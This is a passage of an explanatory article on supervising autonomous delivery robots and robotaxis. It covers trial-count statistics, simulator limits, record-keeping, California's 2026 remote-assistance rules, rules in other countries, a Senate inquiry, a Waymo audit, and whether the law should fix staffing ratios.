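Suppose the robot acts dangerously on 1 percent of wrong answers. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials without an error is 0.99ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 percent, the company needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

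n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore needs 299 trials without an error, 473 if it allows one error, or 628 if it allows two. For error-free trials, dividing 3 by the claimed error rate gives the approximate number needed, so a claim of less than one error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials.

A fairly good robot can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5 percent, it has a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without an error. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is 74 percent. The company should choose the number of trials and permitted errors in advance. If it fixes the software after a failure, it has to restart the count from zero.

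Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on how often people give wrong answers. Suppose the supervisor is wrong once in 200 requests, the robot acts dangerously on 1 percent of those answers, and the team makes 67 requests an hour. That is one dangerous action every 300 hours or so. A company with 100 such teams would have one about every three hours, so it should probably ask for a much lower rate. (These figures are illustrative, as are those in the next two paragraphs.)

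Trials with people are harder to count because results from the same person tend to be similar. Suppose ten supervisors each check 30 unsafe proposals, and the correlation between two results from the same person is 0.1. A standard correction divides the 300 trials by 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, which leaves the equivalent of 77 independent trials. Even with no errors, the trials would show only that the error rate is below about 4 percent.

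These trials are also slow, because planted mistakes have to be rare. If one request in 50 contains a mistake, presenting 299 mistakes takes about 223 hours of simulated work. The quiet-period test is even slower, at two hours per trial. Twenty successes in a row would show only that supervisors fail less than 14 percent of the time. That is useful, but the company shouldn't describe it as proof that supervisors stay alert.

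### What a simulator can't show

People in a simulator know that nobody will get hurt, so they may worry less than they would with a real child near the robot. They usually also know that someone is watching them, which may make them more careful than they would be during normal work. A test lasting a few days can't show how carefully they will check proposals after six months of good ones.

A simulator contains only situations that someone recorded or thought of. Waymo uses playback of real events to train its agents, and May Mobility creates simulations of sessions that its agents could have handled better. But if a supervisor chooses a different path from the one in the recording, the software has to estimate how other road users, such as cyclists, would have reacted.

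The company can't learn from a simulator how often its robots will meet cyclists, burst pipes and blocked ramps on its streets. After the simulated tests, it could start with two robots per supervisor and a colleague nearby, then add robots as long as waits and errors stay within the limits.

### Which records to keep

Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the remote assistance tool, and links the session to that person. For the delivery company, a record that starts there would leave out the wait. It should begin when the robot sends its request, and include:

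- when the supervisor opened the request and when they answered;
- the picture they saw, with its delay;
- the answer, and what the robot then did;
- the version of the work agreement in force;
- how many robots were moving and how many were waiting.

A wrong answer could come from carelessness or from a blurred camera, so the picture the supervisor saw matters. May Mobility records its agents' screens, but once a session ends it doesn't keep the raw data it streamed to them. The company also needs its random sample of the decisions robots made without asking the supervisor.

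Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time. Both measures are useful, but rewarding short handling times could encourage hasty answers. Companies should check a larger share of the approvals given by unusually fast supervisors.

### California's rules

In its April 2026 announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the California DMV describes the state's new rules as the most comprehensive in the country.

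The section on remote assistants in California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7* requires a company to explain how it assigns requests and how it decides how many assistants must be available at a given time. It doesn't set a ratio of assistants to vehicles. Assistants need a valid driving licence, as well as training and certification for each type of request they answer. They must also be able to immobilise a vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop.

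Remote drivers face stricter rules. Each needs an individual permit. They must have held a licence for the previous three years without being at fault in a collision that hurt someone, and must have had no conviction for drink- or drug-driving in the previous ten years.

An earlier draft would have required permits for remote assistants too. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department dropped this requirement because assistants don't drive and may change jobs often. But their answers can still cause driving errors, as when the agent in Austin gave one that sent a car past a school bus. Certifying assistants for each type of request seems more relevant to that mistake than requiring a clean driving record.

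The same requirements apply once a company moves from testing to regular service. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* adds response times for driverless vehicles under 10,001 pounds. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to certify that:

- staff who know the vehicle's situation answer calls to an emergency line within 30 seconds;
- emergency workers beside a vehicle can reach such staff within 30 seconds through a voice device;
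- the company tells its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's electronic order.

The section on remote assistants doesn't set a time limit for answering the cars' own requests, so a car at a dark traffic light could still wait much longer than 30 seconds.

These rules apply to vehicles on public roads, so sidewalk robots may come under different state or city rules. The 30-second limit is still a useful test for the delivery team. The supervisor is busy 56 percent of the time, and under the model's assumptions, 37 percent of jobs in progress have more than 30 seconds left. If the supervisor always finished the current job first, about one emergency call in five would miss the limit (an illustrative figure). Someone else should answer the emergency line, or the supervisor has to interrupt the current job to answer it.

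The article also requires vehicles to record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, and companies must keep the data for three years. A 30-second recording may be too short to explain a supervisor's mistake. If a robot set off 40 seconds after a bad approval and then hit someone, the minimum recording wouldn't include the approval.

California can enforce its rules in several ways. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that police can issue a notice when they see an apparent traffic violation, and the company then has 72 hours to respond. The department can also restrict a company's operations. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, citing repeated entries into active construction zones,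 including three cars entering the same closure. Good answers from remote staff won't protect a company's permission to operate if its vehicles don't detect when they need help.

### Rules in other countries and for drones

Authorities elsewhere have chosen quite different things to regulate:

| Text | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| California's 2026 rules | Response times for emergency workers, and qualifications; no ratio for remote assistants |
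| Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving and 2022 ordinance | Duties and a technical qualification; no ratio |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Duties, with details left to regulations, licences and permits; no ratio in the Act |
| China's 2023 guide to automated transport services | A ratio of at least one remote safety officer to three driverless taxis |
| US Part 107 rules for small drones | One drone per pilot at a time, unless the regulator grants a waiver; pilots need a certificate |

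German law defines a role called the technical supervisor, who must be able to switch off the vehicle's autonomous driving function and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. The approval power is close to a consent rule. The supervisor must act promptly when the vehicle signals a problem, but the law doesn't specify a number of seconds. The 2022 ordinance required a driving licence and an engineering degree or comparable technical qualification, which is a demanding standard for work that mostly involves deciding things like whether a car can pass a parked van.

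Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed operator responsible for detecting and responding to problems when a vehicle travels without a person in charge on board. It also creates permits for automated passenger services. A permit can carry its own conditions, so a company has to check both its permit and the Act to find out whether it must meet a staffing level.

A guide that China's Ministry of Transport issued on a trial basis allows remote supervision of fully driverless taxis only if the city government agrees.

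The US drone rule bars one pilot from operating several drones at once without a waiver, even if the drones fly themselves. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed separate rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, so a drone company must check which rules cover its flights. A company in any of these places should check for amendments before hiring, especially where the rules began as a trial.

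### What the companies told the Senate inquiry

In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles needed remote help. His office reports that all seven refused to disclose this. The report comes from one senator's office rather than a Senate committee, but the office published the companies' letters, which support its account.

Some of the companies explained why they withheld the data. May Mobility wrote that there is no standard way to count sessions, so comparing companies could be misleading. Waymo wrote that its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers, so the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well they drive. These are fair objections to ranking companies, but they don't justify withholding everything. A company could report the requests that agents answered, the time each took and the longest waits, and define its terms.

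Motional disclosed that about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 percent by 2026. This suggests that its cars got better at passing these obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have gone up or down.

Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and says that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote assistance. When staff only give advice, the longer wait for a person to read the scene probably matters more than the transmission delay. Waymo says the total time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". Tesla's missing figure matters more than Aurora's, because Tesla's operators can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

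The office also criticised Waymo for using agents in the Philippines, who hold Philippine driving licences and make up about half of its remote assistance workforce. Waymo says it trains them on the road rules where its cars operate and gives the most complex emergencies to staff in the United States. California's section on remote assistants requires a valid licence without specifying the issuing country. Testing agents on the rules of the city they serve would address the concern more directly than requiring a licence from either country.

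### The audit of Waymo's remote assistance

In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance against the AVSC's best practice. That document distinguishes assistance from driving, and covers training and how assistants should respond to requests. Auditors spent several days watching training and daily work at one of Waymo's centres. Waymo says the auditors confirmed that its policies and practices followed the document. It also says it knows of no earlier audit of this kind.

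The audit of Waymo is better evidence than a company's own declaration, such as Aurora's statement that its remote assistance conforms to the same standard. But the account of the audit comes from Waymo, and an industry group wrote the standard. The audit covered training, procedures and whether the work counted as assistance. Waymo's summary doesn't mention a test with thousands of simultaneous requests or with deliberately wrong answers, so the blackout in December 2025 and the school-bus case in January 2026 don't show that the auditors were wrong. A delivery company that commissions an audit should ask the auditor to run the six tests as well as read the handbook.

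### Federal rules in preparation

The US has no federal standard for remote assistance. NHTSA has started work on ways to test automated vehicles. Its entry in the federal regulatory agenda describes "behavioral competencies" that a vehicle would have to demonstrate in objective, repeatable tests. The agenda listed the work at its earliest stage, with a first request for public comment scheduled for October 2026.

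NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants final requirements before the end of President Trump's term, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Morrison also told companies to keep their cars from interfering with emergency crews, who don't bring extra people to move the cars.

The agenda entry doesn't mention remote staff. A test of whether a car can pass a construction zone alone wouldn't show what happens when 50 cars need help with the same zone. Congress could act separately. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* describes the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill that would set federal safety standards and give NHTSA more authority.

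### Should the law fix a ratio?

The best argument for a fixed ratio is that an inspector can check it by counting people and vehicles. Companies have been unwilling to publish how often their vehicles need help, and without that information a regulator can't judge whether a company has enough staff. A ratio also stops a company from cutting staff after a few quiet months.

China's ratio can also provide spare capacity for emergencies. In the earlier blackout example, which uses illustrative figures, keeping all 1,000 cars in one city moving took at least 167 agents. China's ratio would have required 334, twice that minimum.

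If all 3,000 of Waymo's vehicles were in service, the same ratio of one agent for every three vehicles would require 1,000 agents on duty instead of about 70. On ordinary days, most would have very little to do. If each car needed 30 seconds of help an hour, an agent with three cars would work for a minute and a half every hour, and could easily be slow to react when something serious happened.

A fixed ratio also gives companies less reason to make vehicles that need less help, because they would have to employ the same number of people anyway. It sets the same limit for a robot waiting beside a wall as for a car on a fast road. Even a strict ratio can allow too many robots per supervisor. If each of three robots drove for a minute and then needed a minute of help, one supervisor couldn't keep up.

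California sets a response time and asks how the company decides on staffing. This approach is more promising, provided the regulator checks the answer. I would also have the company show, in a witnessed test, how many vehicles its staff can handle when requests surge. It would then have to park vehicles whenever demand approached that limit. If a company won't share the data needed for such a test, a strict ratio is a reasonable substitute.
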